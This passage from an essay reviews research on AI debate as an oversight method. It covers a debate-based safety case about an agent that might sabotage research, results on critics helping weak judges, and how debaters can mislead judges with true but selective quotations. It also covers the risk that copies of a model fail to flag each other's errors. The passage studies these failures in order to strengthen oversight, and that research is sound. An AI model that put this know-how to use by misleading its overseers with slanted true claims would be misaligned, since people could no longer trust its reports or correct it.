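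Theorem 1 does not apply to the digit game, the hidden-text debates or doubly-efficient debate. In the first two, the agents can consult the source throughout, and the judge receives a growing record. In doubly-efficient debate, an outside answer enters the debate when B disputes a step. The theorem would apply to a hidden-text debate in which the models read the story once, lost access to it and then saw only the previous round's arguments.

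The data processing inequality still limits the judge. In a debate over the abstract on compound K, if neither side mentions the mice, the judge cannot learn about them.

Shin's concern about copies also has some merit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that once the system is in use, people should trust A's output unless B objects, without any human ratings. If A and B are copies that misread the same sentence, as Ji's debaters often did, B will not object to the mistakes A is likely to make.

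The safety case that Shin criticises makes its assumption openly. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, considers an AI agent that might sabotage research inside an AI company. The argument needs four claims:

- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest in use.
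- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Shin is right that the case depends heavily on the step from good debating to honesty. But Buhl presents this step as a claim that needs support and identifies research problems that would have to be solved first. Even proving it would leave Shin's question partly open, because an honest agent can still give reasons that go beyond its source.

### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

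*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges who could already see everything they needed. A stronger model, the proposer, offered a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. The weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. A program could check the answers to all 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles.

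In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
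|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt, mainly because that prompt improved the judge's score without a critic. The differences for the last two pairs could be due to chance. In the three pairs that improved, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad work.

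Elasky and colleagues distinguish between a judge that treats a critique as a claim to verify and one that treats it as testimony to summarise. Their post on the study, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives an example of each. In the example of verification, the problem asked for a tree (a branching network) of n points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to s. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic pointed out that the minimum for three points is 5, so a total of 3 is impossible, the judge worked this out for itself and changed its verdict.

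In the other example, the critic correctly observed that a program failed when n was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, and the judge confidently rejected the criticism.

In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The lack of improvement could therefore be due to a weak critic, a judge who doesn't check, or both. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

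Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. For the three pairs that improved, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. One independent critique may therefore be enough to check answers like these, although longer debates might still be useful in training. The result also suggests that debate can help without new evidence, by making an error easier for the judge to find.

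On these three pairs, the judge's score after reading the critique was within three points of the critic's own score. Someone who already trusted the critic could have asked it directly and done about as well. Oversight is most needed when nobody can trust the critic, but the study did not train critics to mislead.

Elasky and colleagues also tried debates on mathematics problems. Models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, so exposing a bad step didn't show that the answer was wrong. This supports Shin's distinction between accurate answers and sound reasoning. Elasky and colleagues suggest grading the steps against a written list of requirements, so that the judge would assess the reasoning as well as the answer.

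### Settling a debate by an outside standard

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a format for recording what a system claimed, what evidence it had and how it reached a verdict. They argue that a debate counts as a test of a claim only under four conditions. The proposer and critic must work in separate contexts, the critic must succeed by finding faults, and the two must not start with identical beliefs. Finally, agreement between the debaters is not enough to settle the verdict. Something outside them must do so, such as a judge, a formal checker or an audited record of evidence.

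One of their examples is the argument that schools should fund music lessons because pupils who take them score higher in mathematics. A critic can point out that richer families may both pay for lessons and help with homework. But if the only evidence is observed scores, debate cannot establish how much the lessons themselves raise scores. The system should report the range of effects the evidence allows, or postpone a verdict and name the missing evidence, such as a trial that assigns lessons at random.

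This is a sensible rule for debates that would otherwise end in a vote, but Chang and Chang have not tested it. An outside standard can also check only what it is given. Chang and Chang's method uses a fixed rule to determine which arguments survive, but a model or a person must first identify the arguments and decide which ones conflict.

### True but misleading evidence

Suppose two models debate whether the hidden abstract shows that compound K works in people. One argues that it does and quotes "Compound K lowered blood pressure", which passes an exact-match check. In consultancy, the judge might never learn more, but in a debate the opponent can quote "in mice at high doses", which also passes, and the judge can see that the first quotation left out this context.

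This reply has some experimental support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of human judges' errors in earlier consultancy experiments to advisers obscuring the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found that selecting more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate. With an opponent present, persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. Irving and colleagues would strengthen the incentive to be honest by telling judges to punish misleading statements that the other agent exposes.

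But the opponent must be able to see the missing context. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the whole story, but a model that reports on its own experiment might have information its opponent lacks, such as the results of a failed run. The rules must also let the opponent show the context. In the digit game, liars were especially good at passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest player couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

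A judge may see the context and still give it too little weight. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied model judges that gave one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence even though they could have called it mixed. When the judges had to list the evidence on both sides first, they usually wrote down the opposing evidence and then ruled against it. These judges were not hearing a debate, but a debate judge could likewise note an opponent's correction and still rule against it.

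The problem can also remain when the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can win with accurate enough claims while choosing among them to convey something else to the judge. In a debate about whether a study used mice, for example, a debater might choose true details that make a rival drug look dangerous. An opponent rewarded only for winning the argument about mice has no reason to correct that impression. The paper's partial remedy is to have the opponent look for a persistent slant across several rounds as well as for errors in single claims. This limits the particular strategy studied in the paper, but it gives the judge more work.
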